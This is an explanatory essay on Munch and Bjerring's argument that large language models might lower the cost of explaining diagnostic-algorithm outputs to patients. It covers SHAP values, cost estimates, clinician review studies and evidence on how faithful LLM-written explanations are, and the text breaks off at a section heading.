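# Munch and Bjerring on large language models and the right to explanation

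## What is the cost problem for the right to explanation?

The right to explanation is the moral claim of a person subject to a high-stakes automated decision to have its grounds explained. If an algorithm classifies a patient's tumour as malignant, the patient may have a claim to know why. Some laws contain a related legal right. Interest in the idea grew as banks, courts, employers and hospitals began to use opaque algorithms. Some are opaque because a company keeps their workings secret, and others because they have learned their own route from inputs to outputs, which not even their designers understand. Most of the debate concerns this opacity. The cost problem arises even when someone can explain the output, because putting the explanation into a form that each patient can use may cost so much that it becomes doubtful whether patients have a right to it.

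Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring, philosophers at Aarhus University in Denmark, named the cost problem. In their four-page article *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* (2024), they ask whether large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can answer questions in ordinary language, could reduce the expense. They answer that LLMs probably can, "but only with serious ethical costs". The Journal of Medical Ethics published the article online on 12 September 2024 and in print in July 2025. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply specifically to it, though philosophers have continued to debate the right to explanation, which Munch and Bjerring take for granted.

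### The case for the right, and the doubts

Munch and Bjerring give two reasons for the right to explanation. The first is autonomy. A patient who cannot find out why she received a diagnosis, or why the hospital recommends a treatment, will struggle to make an informed decision about her health. The second is that explanations help people detect and contest mistakes. A patient who knows which facts led to the output can object that one of them is wrong or should not have counted. Medical algorithms also learn from datasets so large that people may miss the biases in them, and explanations raise the chance of finding some.

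For an individual patient, autonomy is probably the stronger ground for a right to explanation. She may well notice a family history in her file that isn't hers. Bias is harder for her to notice, because it usually shows up as a pattern across many patients, which one patient's explanation doesn't contain. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) similarly says in *The Right to Explanation* that US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns in hiring because unfairness is hard to detect in a single case.

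Munch and Bjerring allow exceptions for emergencies, when there may be no time to explain, and for patients who lack the capacity to understand an explanation. Otherwise, they think it desirable for patients to get explanations from both doctors and algorithms, especially from algorithms, whose decisions are usually less transparent.

Limiting the right to high-stakes decisions excludes less than one might expect. In *Algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) reject what they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, on which high-stakes decisions give rise to a right to explanation and low-stakes decisions do not. Their reason is that a decision that matters little by itself can belong to a series that matters a great deal. For example, a scheduling algorithm might move a patient back two days each time she asks for an appointment. No single delay would do her much harm, but thirty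 of them over a long illness might. They argue that in cases like this even a low-stakes decision may give rise to the right. This makes the cost problem worse, because a hospital would have more decisions to explain and would first have to work out which of its small decisions add up to serious harm.

The abstract of the cost paper refers to a consensus that the right exists. This is too strong, because Munch and Bjerring themselves cite two critics before granting the initial case for the right and moving on.

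One of them is the philosopher Elanor Taylor. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would serve fairness and autonomy, but holds that a right exists only if these benefits justify the burden of providing them. She raises three difficulties:

- For complex systems, nobody may be able to say reliably which factors made the difference.
- People sometimes want the reason behind a factor. An applicant who hears that her short loan history sank her mortgage may want to know whether the lender treats loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or as a stand-in for wealth. Taylor doubts that an automated system has reasons at all, and compares asking it for them to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.
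- Taking the demand seriously would mean overhauling whole industries, medicine among them, and scrutinising them far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers or actuaries.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, though she concedes it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy. The point about overhauling industries is also an argument from cost, but it concerns the cost of disclosure, which a cheaper way of talking to patients would hardly reduce.

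The other critic, Da Silva (2023), writes about medicine directly. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* attacks a political argument for explainable systems. Roughly, the argument is that people have a claim to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, so high-stakes AI is legitimate only if someone can explain it. Da Silva thinks the most plausible version shows only that the public should hear why the AI is permitted. A regulator could explain that once for each tool, for example by citing its accuracy in trials. If patients had no further claim, nobody would need to explain each patient's output, and the cost problem would disappear. But the autonomy ground does not depend on political legitimacy, so this objection does not defeat it. It still faces the more general objections Da Silva reports, such as that non-explainable AI is often more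 accurate and that human medical decisions are often opaque too.

More recent work has added to the doubts. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases the supposed right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people want from it. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the Journal of Business Ethics, argue that demanding reliable, checkable explanations makes decisions less accurate wherever the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered along the way. Telling malignant from benign tumours is probably not such a case, since a biopsy can usually settle the answer, but choosing a treatment seems more like one.

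Much of this criticism challenges the inference from the value of explanations to a duty to provide them, rather than the value itself. The cost of providing explanations also bears on that inference.

### What a suitable explanation must do

Munch and Bjerring set a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation should show which factors made a difference to the output and how. If a model predicts a high risk of pancreatic cancer, for example, the explanation might identify the parts of the patient's data that contributed most to the prediction. It should also fit the patient's level of understanding and leave out whatever is irrelevant to her, because too much information can make an informed decision harder.

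To find the factors, they turn to explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods that describe what influenced a model's output. Their main example is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. A SHAP value is a number saying how far one input feature moved the model's output for one case up or down from the average output. The method adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members, with the features as the team:

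$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S is any group of features that excludes feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights this change by the share of all possible orders of revealing the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$, across all those possible orders.

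In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that a tumour is malignant from its size and density. Without either input, the model gives 0.20, the average for all patients. It gives 0.50 with size alone, 0.30 with density alone, and 0.80 with both.

| Order in which the model learns the features | Size adds | Density adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size, then density | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
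| Density, then size | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two values sum to 0.60, which is the rise from 0.20 to 0.80. Size adds 0.30 when the model receives it first, and density adds 0.10 when it comes first, for a total of 0.40. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both features, and the formula splits it evenly between them.

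Even if these numbers describe the algorithm well, they do little for the patient. Someone has to tell her that the size of the tumour raised the estimate about twice as much as its density did, and what density means in this context. She might also mistake 0.40 and 0.20 for two separate chances of having cancer. Real cases have many more features, and analysts often display SHAP values for a whole set of cases in a summary plot. A technically trained person may be able to read such a plot, but most patients will not. Munch and Bjerring stress that there is no mechanical way to turn it into something useful for a given patient. That requires what they call a mediating specialist, a human expert who knows the medical field, can interpret the SHAP values, and can explain them in terms the patient will understand.

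### Where the costs come from

Some of the costs are fixed, meaning they depend little on how many patients want an explanation. A hospital has to develop or buy an XAI system, install it and maintain it. Munch and Bjerring mention computing resources, specialised staff and regular updates. The computing can be considerable, because an exact SHAP calculation needs the value of $v$ for every possible group of features. There are four groups in the tumour example but more than a million for a model with twenty features, so practical tools often approximate the result.

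Other costs are variable: they recur with every patient. The main one is the specialist's time, and Munch and Bjerring call this human labour the main driver of the cost problem, since so far only people have been able to give explanations that suit the person and the situation. (An LLM that took over the specialist's part would attack this cost.)

Munch and Bjerring give no figures for the length of a conversation, a specialist's pay or the number of patients who would ask. Their claim that the specialist's time is the main cost is plausible for a large hospital, which can spread its fixed costs over many patients but needs more of the specialist's time for each one. For a clinic that runs an algorithm a few dozen times a year, the fixed costs might well be larger. Doctors already discuss diagnoses with patients, so the relevant cost is what explaining the algorithm adds to that conversation.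 Vredenburgh is more optimistic about the technical side and describes explanations of algorithms as possible and cheap. She has in mind a simpler model that uses explicit rules to imitate the complex one.

### From expensive explanations to no right

Munch and Bjerring say that the cost problem threatens the net benefit of using automated systems, and that it also threatens to undermine the case for a right to explanation. They don't spell out how the second threat works, but they cite Vredenburgh for it, and her theory of rights supplies the missing steps. For her a right is a constraint on what decision-makers may do. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. A cost is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The argument then seems to be:

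1. People have a right to something only if others can provide it at a tolerable cost.
2. An explanation does its job for a patient only if it is personalised.
3. Personalised explanations take up a specialist's time for every patient.
4. That cost is intolerable.
5. So patients have no right to explanation.

Vredenburgh herself raises much the same worry as a dilemma. Simple explanations may be too crude to be useful, while most of the people who need explanations cannot understand detailed ones. Tailoring each explanation would solve this but would cost decision-makers too much. She keeps the right but narrows what it covers. In her version, people are entitled to a high-level description of the rules behind a decision, together with either the reasons for those rules or the general causal facts that would help them get a better result. They are also entitled to free help from an expert.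 She argues that all of this is affordable.

The disagreement is therefore about whether patients can demand personalised explanations. Munch and Bjerring write that explanations should "ideally" be personalised, but an unaffordable ideal is weak evidence against a right to something more modest. Their reply is that without mediating specialists, XAI methods are likely to leave patients overloaded, confused or no better informed, and such explanations do nothing for autonomy. Vredenburgh partly concedes this, which is why she adds the experts. She cites an attempt in Indiana to automate welfare eligibility, where people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could ring to ask which form was missing. She thinks such experts are affordable because they mostly need to know how an institution works, and much less about each decision. That may be true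 of welfare offices, but a patient with a tumour wants to know about her own case, and an expert who talks her through it looks very much like the mediating specialist whose time created the cost problem.

Vredenburgh also writes that when stakes are high and an institution distributes benefits, the free experts could be AI systems that answer people's questions. She sees a stronger case for human experts when the institution distributes harms or entitlements. A cancer diagnosis seems to count as an entitlement, at least in countries where patients are entitled to care, so on her view it is a poor case for replacing the human expert with AI.

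The claim that the cost is intolerable is the least supported part of the argument. To show it, one would have to estimate the cost and compare it with what patients lose by not understanding. Other patients might have a strong complaint against paying for explanations if the same money could buy their treatment, but how strong depends on the amounts.

A very high cost could either outweigh the right to explanation or show that no such right exists, and Munch and Bjerring do not choose between these possibilities. If the cost outweighs the right, a patient who gets no explanation still goes without something the hospital owed her, and the hospital should offer what it can and look for a cheaper method. Vredenburgh and Taylor take the second view, that the cost shows there is no right, and this reading best fits the wording of the cost paper. The existence of the right would then depend on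 the price of labour and software, and a hospital that found a cheap way to explain its algorithm could acquire a duty it did not have before. This sounds odd but may be correct. Nobody had a claim to a brain scan in 1900, for example. It would also make language models more important, because they might help to create the right as well as to fulfil it.

The numbered argument leaves out the possibility that a hospital, which is free not to use an opaque algorithm, takes on the cost of explaining the outputs when it chooses to use one. That cost may be part of the price of the algorithm, and a hospital that can't afford the explanations should do without it. This reading fits well with the other threat that Munch and Bjerring name, to the net benefit of automation. Vredenburgh goes some way towards it, holding that where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements,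 the right sometimes rules out opaque procedures altogether. But she also thinks that banning complex procedures across the board would sacrifice too much. If an algorithm finds tumours that doctors miss, patients' health would suffer without it. The argument that the hospital has accepted the burden is therefore strong when the hospital bought the algorithm to save money, and much weaker when the algorithm is more accurate than anything else available. As it stands, the cost problem gives some reason to doubt that every patient has a claim to a human specialist's time, but it does not show that patients have no claim to an explanation.

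European law places the burden of explanation on the organisation that uses the system, but for now a patient who wants to know why a diagnostic algorithm called her tumour malignant will often have no explicit right to an explanation. Douglas's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the relevant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 is among those requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation, and a diagnosis that a doctor makes with an algorithm's help is probably not solely automated. The EU's AI Act is more explicit. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by certain decisions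 can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I instead, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left medical devices there. Article 86 therefore does not cover a diagnostic device unless its use also appears in Annex III, an overlap that the Omnibus recognises as possible. The Omnibus did not change or postpone Article 86, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. But it did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone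 can rely on Article 86 before then.

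## How would a language model explain a diagnosis, and what would it save?

If human labour is what makes explanations expensive, an obvious remedy is to hand the explaining to software. Munch and Bjerring illustrate this with a hospital that uses an opaque algorithm to classify tumours as malignant or benign. The algorithm's inputs include the tumour's size, shape and density and the patient's medical history. To explain its outputs, the hospital would:

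1. Add a program that calculates the SHAP values for each patient's case.
2. Collect a varied set of cases, each with its inputs, its SHAP values and the algorithm's classification.
3. Have medical experts imagine questions that patients might ask about these cases, and write answers for people with different needs and levels of understanding.
4. Fine-tune an LLM on this material, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Each example contains a case, a question and the expert's answer, and the training adjusts the LLM until it produces similar answers itself.
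5. Let real patients put their questions to the LLM, which answers from each patient's own inputs, SHAP values and classification.

The LLM cannot see how the diagnostic algorithm works internally. It learns how experts put SHAP values into words, so its account of the algorithm can hardly be more accurate than those values.

Munch and Bjerring write that the LLM would interpret the SHAP summary plot for patients. This is a small mistake, because that plot covers many patients, and explaining one patient's diagnosis requires her own SHAP values. Analysts often display these in a waterfall plot, which shows how each feature moves the output from the average to hers. The mistake doesn't undermine the proposal, since the training examples in step 4 include the values for each case. It is also easy to make. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten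 clinicians reviewed individual patients' cases with four kinds of explanation and rated the summary plot highest.

The paper includes a sample answer to a patient whose tumour the algorithm has classified as benign. She reads that its size and density "were key considerations", that her family's medical history played a minor role, and that her overall health and recent tests "contributed positively to the diagnosis". She learns which factors counted, but not how much, and mostly not in which direction. For example, the tumour's size might have raised the estimated risk while its density lowered it by more. "Contributed positively" is also ambiguous. In everyday English it suggests that her good health pointed towards a benign tumour, but in SHAP a positive contribution raises the output, so if the output is the chance of malignancy, the phrase would mean that her health made cancer look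 more likely.

An expert could easily write a better example for the LLM to imitate. For an invented patient, it might read: "The program estimated an 8% chance that your tumour is malignant, compared with 20% for its average patient. The tumour's small size lowered the estimate by 9 points and its low density by 5, while your family history raised it by 2." Some patients would want fewer numbers, but every version should say which factors raised the estimate and which lowered it.

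A hospital might not need to fine-tune a model. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) presents a software package that uses an OpenAI model to explain SHAP charts in their medical context. Lay people rated the clarity of the charts at 1.55 on their own, 2.64 with a generic explanation, and 3.28 with a contextual one. The experiment was small and preliminary, and a reader can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the algorithm.

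### TalkToModel

Munch and Bjerring cite TalkToModel as evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built the system, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), to let people ask questions about a predictive model in plain English. It predates ChatGPT, and its language model is tiny by current standards.

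Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with a conventional point-and-click dashboard.

| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that healthcare workers completed | 86.2% | 74.7% |
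| Healthcare workers' accuracy on completed questions | 91.8% | 66.1% |
| Machine-learning group's accuracy on completed questions | 100% | 62.5% |
| Median time per question | 76.3 seconds | 158.8 seconds |

Healthcare workers correctly answered roughly 79% of all questions, including those they gave up on, with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Almost half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction, which an explanation for a patient has to convey.

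These are large differences, but the LLM in TalkToModel does only part of the job that Munch and Bjerring have in mind. It translates the user's question into a command, such as one to raise everybody's body mass index by ten and predict again. Ordinary software then runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten template. Slack and colleagues chose templates so that the answers would contain nothing an LLM had made up, and left LLM-written answers to future work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an LLM can work out what people are asking, but not that it can write accurate explanations for different patients, which is the mediating specialist's main task. Errors are also possible with templates. In a separate test on questions about the diabetes data, the best translator produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time, and a wrong command can produce a correct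 answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

The study also included no patients. Participants answered set questions about other people's data, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for data point 49, rather than about their own diagnoses. The comparison with a dashboard is also of limited use for the cost problem. Munch and Bjerring already assume that most patients can't read such displays, and they need to know how the system compares with a human specialist.

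### What patients want to know

Suppose the LLM does describe the SHAP values well. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current XAI methods would still leave many reasonable questions unanswered. Following the philosopher John Passmore, they think that what counts as a good explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking. A patient with a serious diagnosis may be puzzled in several ways:

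- She may want to know how certain the diagnosis is before she agrees to an operation. The answer has to cover the algorithm's accuracy and the doctor's reasons for relying on it.
- She may be surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms has a different disease. She then needs a contrastive explanation, meaning one that covers why she has this disease rather than that one.
- She may suspect that something has gone wrong, or that the algorithm's developer has a conflict of interest. In that case she may want an effective way to contest the result, such as a second opinion, more than she wants an explanation.

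A dialogue with what-if questions partly answers this objection. TalkToModel can search for changes to a patient's data that would have reversed the prediction. With a tumour classifier, the patient might learn that the output would have been "benign" if the tumour had been a centimetre smaller, which is a contrastive explanation. TalkToModel can also report how often the model is wrong about similar patients. Ploug and Holm also complain that XAI mostly describes how a system works in general, not why it gave this output for this patient. That criticism is fair for summary plots, but not for SHAP values for a single case.

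The LLM cannot answer every question a patient might have. An algorithm that only separates malignant from benign tumours cannot help a patient who thinks she has an infection. What-if answers also describe the algorithm, not the disease. If a lower glucose reading would have reduced the predicted risk, it doesn't follow that lowering the patient's glucose would make her safer. The hospital could give the LLM a fact sheet about who developed the algorithm and how well it performs in different groups, but only the doctor can explain why she followed the algorithm's advice.

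Slack and colleagues found that their system could handle 30 of 31 typical questions from an existing collection. But the collection came from interviews with designers of AI products, and Slack and colleagues left out its "socio-technical" questions, such as what happened to other people who used the model. Ploug and Holm's patients ask some questions of this kind. A hospital should expect some patients to come back to a human after talking to the LLM, and should subtract that staff time from whatever time the LLM saves.

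### The claimed savings

Munch and Bjerring expect savings because LLMs would replace some of the specialists' labour, could produce many explanations at once, and would improve with use.

The last of these is doubtful, because a deployed LLM does not normally get better at explaining through talking to patients. Somebody has to collect the conversations, decide which explanations were good, retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and test it again, and much of that is specialist work. If the hospital replaces its diagnostic algorithm, the experts may also have to write new examples.

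The point about scale holds for generating explanations, since an LLM can produce a paragraph of text at very little cost, but not for having people check them. Munch and Bjerring recognise that checking every explanation would bring back many of the costs the LLM was supposed to save, so they propose selective review. Humans would prioritise explanations that significantly affect care, involve high-stakes decisions or trigger an automatic warning, and would audit a random sample to monitor overall quality.

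This plan would exclude few explanations from review, because the right to explanation mainly concerns high-stakes decisions and every explanation of a cancer diagnosis involves one. The hospital would need a narrower rule, such as reviewing only malignant results or answers that might lead a patient to refuse treatment. Random audits help estimate how often the LLM is wrong, but they protect few individual patients. If 50 out of 10,000 explanations were false, an audit of 5% would find two or three on average.

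A simple formula shows how much depends on the reviewing. Compared with having a specialist give every explanation, the hospital saves

$$N(h - m - rc) - F$$

where $N$ is the number of explanations, $h$ is what a specialist's explanation costs, $m$ is the LLM's cost per explanation, $r$ is the share that humans review, $c$ is the cost of a review, and $F$ is the added fixed cost of the LLM system. $F$ includes the experts' time in step 3, which could be considerable: 5,000 written answers at 30 euros each would come to 150,000 euros.

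In an invented example, let $h$ be 30 euros, $m$ 0.10 euros and $F$ 289,000 euros. The hospital then breaks even as follows:

| Share reviewed ($r$) | Cost of a review ($c$) | Saved per explanation, before fixed costs | Explanations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 euros | 28.90 euros | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 euros | 19.90 euros | about 14,500 |
| 100% | 25 euros | 4.90 euros | about 59,000 |
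| 100% | 30 euros | −0.10 euros | never |

The hospital can afford to review every explanation if a review takes a third as long as giving one. If it takes just as long, the hospital loses money on every patient. In the most favourable row, the hospital breaks even after 10,000 explanations. At 1,000 a year that would take ten years, and by then it would probably have replaced the whole system. If a fifth of patients still needed the full conversation with a specialist, the break-even point would rise to about 12,600.

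These savings are relative to a service that few hospitals are likely to provide at present. For a hospital that currently explains none of its algorithm's outputs, the LLM is a new expense. The cost problem depends on whether that expense is tolerable, and at high volume it might be. With 100,000 explanations, the values in the top row give a cost of about 4 euros per explanation, including fixed costs.

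### Measured staff time

No hospital seems to have published how much staff time LLM explanations of a diagnostic algorithm take. The closest evidence is mostly discouraging and comes from hospitals where an LLM drafts messages to patients and a clinician checks every draft ($r = 1$).

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, used computer logs to time 919 replies by 100 doctors at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The doctors could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. A reply took a median of 157 seconds from a blank page and 153 seconds when the doctor kept at least a tenth of the draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Good drafts shortened the writing from 88 to 74 seconds, but doctors took 53 seconds to begin instead of 34, presumably because they had more to read. If we take the medians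 at face value, reviewing a draft took about 97% as long as writing the reply. With the other values from the example above, the hospital would need over 400,000 explanations to break even.

The Groningen doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered with drafts may have differed from the rest. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomising when doctors got access to the tool. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that doctors with access spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of drafted replies. Those that measured time gave inconsistent results, though many clinicians felt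 less burdened.

Stanford's hospital system has tried something closer to Munch and Bjerring's proposal. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed primary care clinicians who had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft explanations of laboratory, imaging and pathology results. The median clinician thought the tool saved 1.1 minutes per result, though estimates ranged from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. Only 93 of the 244 users responded, and nobody timed them. Such impressions can be too favourable. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that in a later pilot of AI-written discharge summaries, the time saved was modest compared with what doctors perceived.

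In the survey, about 42% of respondents also felt motivated to send patients explanations more often. This would be good for patients, but if clinicians send more explanations, making each one easier to write may not reduce their total work. One clinician wanted to use the drafts more but held back because patients who received them wrote back with more questions.

Better models should reduce the editing, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. They estimate that the best systems would cut a clinician's edits by 25–26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would cut them by only 24%, so much of the editing reflects differences between doctors rather than LLM mistakes. Training small models on 144,000 real conversations improved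 the drafts only slightly, and a large commercial model with good instructions did as well as the best small model after more elaborate training. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that clinicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft before the benefit became substantial. He does not foresee a time when messages go out without a clinician editing them first.

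Language models might save more time on explanations of algorithms than they did in Groningen. The typical reply written from scratch there was 34 words long, so there was little time to save. Interpreting a set of SHAP values and explaining them to a patient might take a specialist a quarter of an hour, and checking a written version could be much quicker.

However, a quick check may miss errors. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. One faulty draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of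 the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, and that 90% said they trusted the tool. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A low $c$ may therefore partly reflect reviewers who have stopped looking for mistakes. A hospital that wants reviews to catch errors should probably allow more time for each one, and would then be able to review only a minority of explanations. Most patients would receive text that no human had checked, so the LLM would have to be accurate without help.

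## Would the explanation be faithful to the algorithm?

Munch and Bjerring doubt that an LLM would always be accurate, because LLMs sometimes fabricate content, such as the titles of books that nobody published, and present it as fact. A patient who receives a fabricated explanation may think she understands why the algorithm gave its output when she doesn't. In the worst case, she may act on it and harm her health.

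Doctors give false explanations too, but Munch and Bjerring consider LLM errors worse. A well-meaning doctor may misunderstand a patient's data but does not make data up. A machine's mistakes can also be more random, more extreme and harder to foresee than a doctor's, which tend to follow familiar patterns. Munch and Bjerring give no error rates for doctors or LLMs, so this does not show that LLMs would mislead patients more often than doctors do.

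Their example of harm is a patient whose disease comes mainly from her lifestyle. An LLM tells her that the main cause is genetic, so she sees no need to change how she lives. This would be a serious mistake about the disease, but the SHAP values that the LLM explains concern only the algorithm's output. The algorithm might rely mostly on a genetic marker, perhaps because the hospital's records contain little about diet or exercise. "Your genes raised the estimate most" would then be true, even if her lifestyle made her ill, and an explanation that named her lifestyle instead would misdescribe the algorithm. She might still draw the wrong conclusion, so the hospital should warn her that the explanation doesn't cover the cause of her illness.

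A faithful explanation matches what it claims to describe, rather than merely sounding right. In the hospital's system, the SHAP values may misdescribe the algorithm, and the LLM's text may misdescribe the SHAP values.

### Do SHAP values describe the algorithm?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call SHAP and similar methods "insincere-by-design". These methods explain an opaque algorithm by building a second, simpler model that gives similar outputs, and people then receive the simpler model's reasons as if they were the algorithm's. Babic and Cohen compare this to a prisoner asking a clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that the lack of one was the reason, without knowing whether the judge cared about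 diplomas.

They also imagine a law school that selects students with a neural network and explains its decisions with a straight-line approximation. An applicant with a very high test score might conclude from the approximation that a college grade average of about 3.0 would get her in, even though the network requires at least 3.4.

The comparison with the clerk is too harsh on SHAP. The clerk never asks the judge anything, but a program that calculates SHAP values works from the algorithm itself, usually by running it many times with some of the patient's data withheld or replaced. If the calculation is exact, the values also add up to the difference between the algorithm's average output and its output for her.

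However, a patient can draw a false conclusion from the individual values even when their total is right. In the earlier tumour example, density had a SHAP value of 0.20 and the final estimate was 0.80. She might infer that the estimate would have been 0.60 without the density reading. It would have been 0.50, because a SHAP value is an average and not the effect of removing one feature. Many programs also replace withheld data with values from other patients. This can create combinations that no real patient has, and how the algorithm handles them may have little bearing on her own case.

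Babic and Cohen are therefore right that such explanations can be poor guides to action. They recommend that where people need to understand a decision, institutions consider a model simple enough to understand directly, and openly accept any loss of accuracy. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, similarly hold that a trustworthy explanation should reflect the processes behind a prediction. SHAP values meet this standard only in part, because they measure how inputs affect the output, not the steps in between.

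### Does the text describe the SHAP values?

Fine-tuning on experts' answers does not guarantee that the LLM will describe the SHAP values correctly. The training makes the experts' wording more probable, one word at a time. If the LLM writes "raised" where the expert wrote "lowered", the meaning is reversed, but training penalises this as only one wrong word among perhaps a hundred. In most of the examples, features will also push the output in the direction that doctors expect, so an LLM can do well by learning what usually raises the risk of cancer while making little use of the SHAP values. It would then go wrong in the unusual cases, where an accurate explanation is most useful.

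Quality ratings may not reveal that an explanation is unfaithful to the algorithm. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), LLM judges rated 660 LLM-written explanations of predictions. Explanations written with the output of SHAP, or of a similar method, LIME, were rated slightly more relevant to experts but no better on the other measures, because LLMs could write coherent explanations from the context alone.

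The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They studied narrative explanations, which are plain-language accounts that an LLM writes from XAI output. Their four datasets cover German loan applications, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students, and none is medical. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome, such as failing the bar exam, and took 100 cases in which the prediction would lead to an adverse decision, such as rejection by a law school.

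Five LLMs then explained each decision to the person concerned. Each model received the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values, along with those values. Another LLM extracted the claims from each explanation so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP values. In a manual check of 100 explanations, it had extracted everything correctly from 94. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct.

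| LLM | Person's data | Direction of influence | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The direction matters most to a patient, because if an explanation reverses it, she is told that a reassuring fact counted against her, or that a worrying one counted in her favour. Each explanation covers three features, so even the lowest error rate, 1.4% per feature, means that roughly 1.4% to 4.2% of explanations contain a reversed direction, depending on how the errors cluster. In a hospital that explains 10,000 diagnoses, that would affect between 140 and 420 patients, or at least 2,900 if the hospital used GPT-4o mini.

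Of the errors about direction, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, made this mistake with 51–59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. Sometimes the explanation followed general assumptions about the subject. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a Saudi employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In other cases the LLM gave a reason even though nothing in the data seemed to support the decision. Some explanations stated that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

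This is evidence against the claim that LLM errors are hard to foresee. At least in this task, most errors about direction were of one kind, and particular values repeatedly triggered them. A hospital could check for these errors before letting patients use the system by testing it on malignant diagnoses where some of the main features pointed towards a benign tumour.

The results may not carry over exactly to a hospital. All the decisions in the study were adverse, so none was equivalent to a benign diagnosis. Nobody had fine-tuned the LLMs on experts' explanations, and stronger models existed by the time the study appeared. More expensive models were more accurate, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

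### Who receives the worse explanations?

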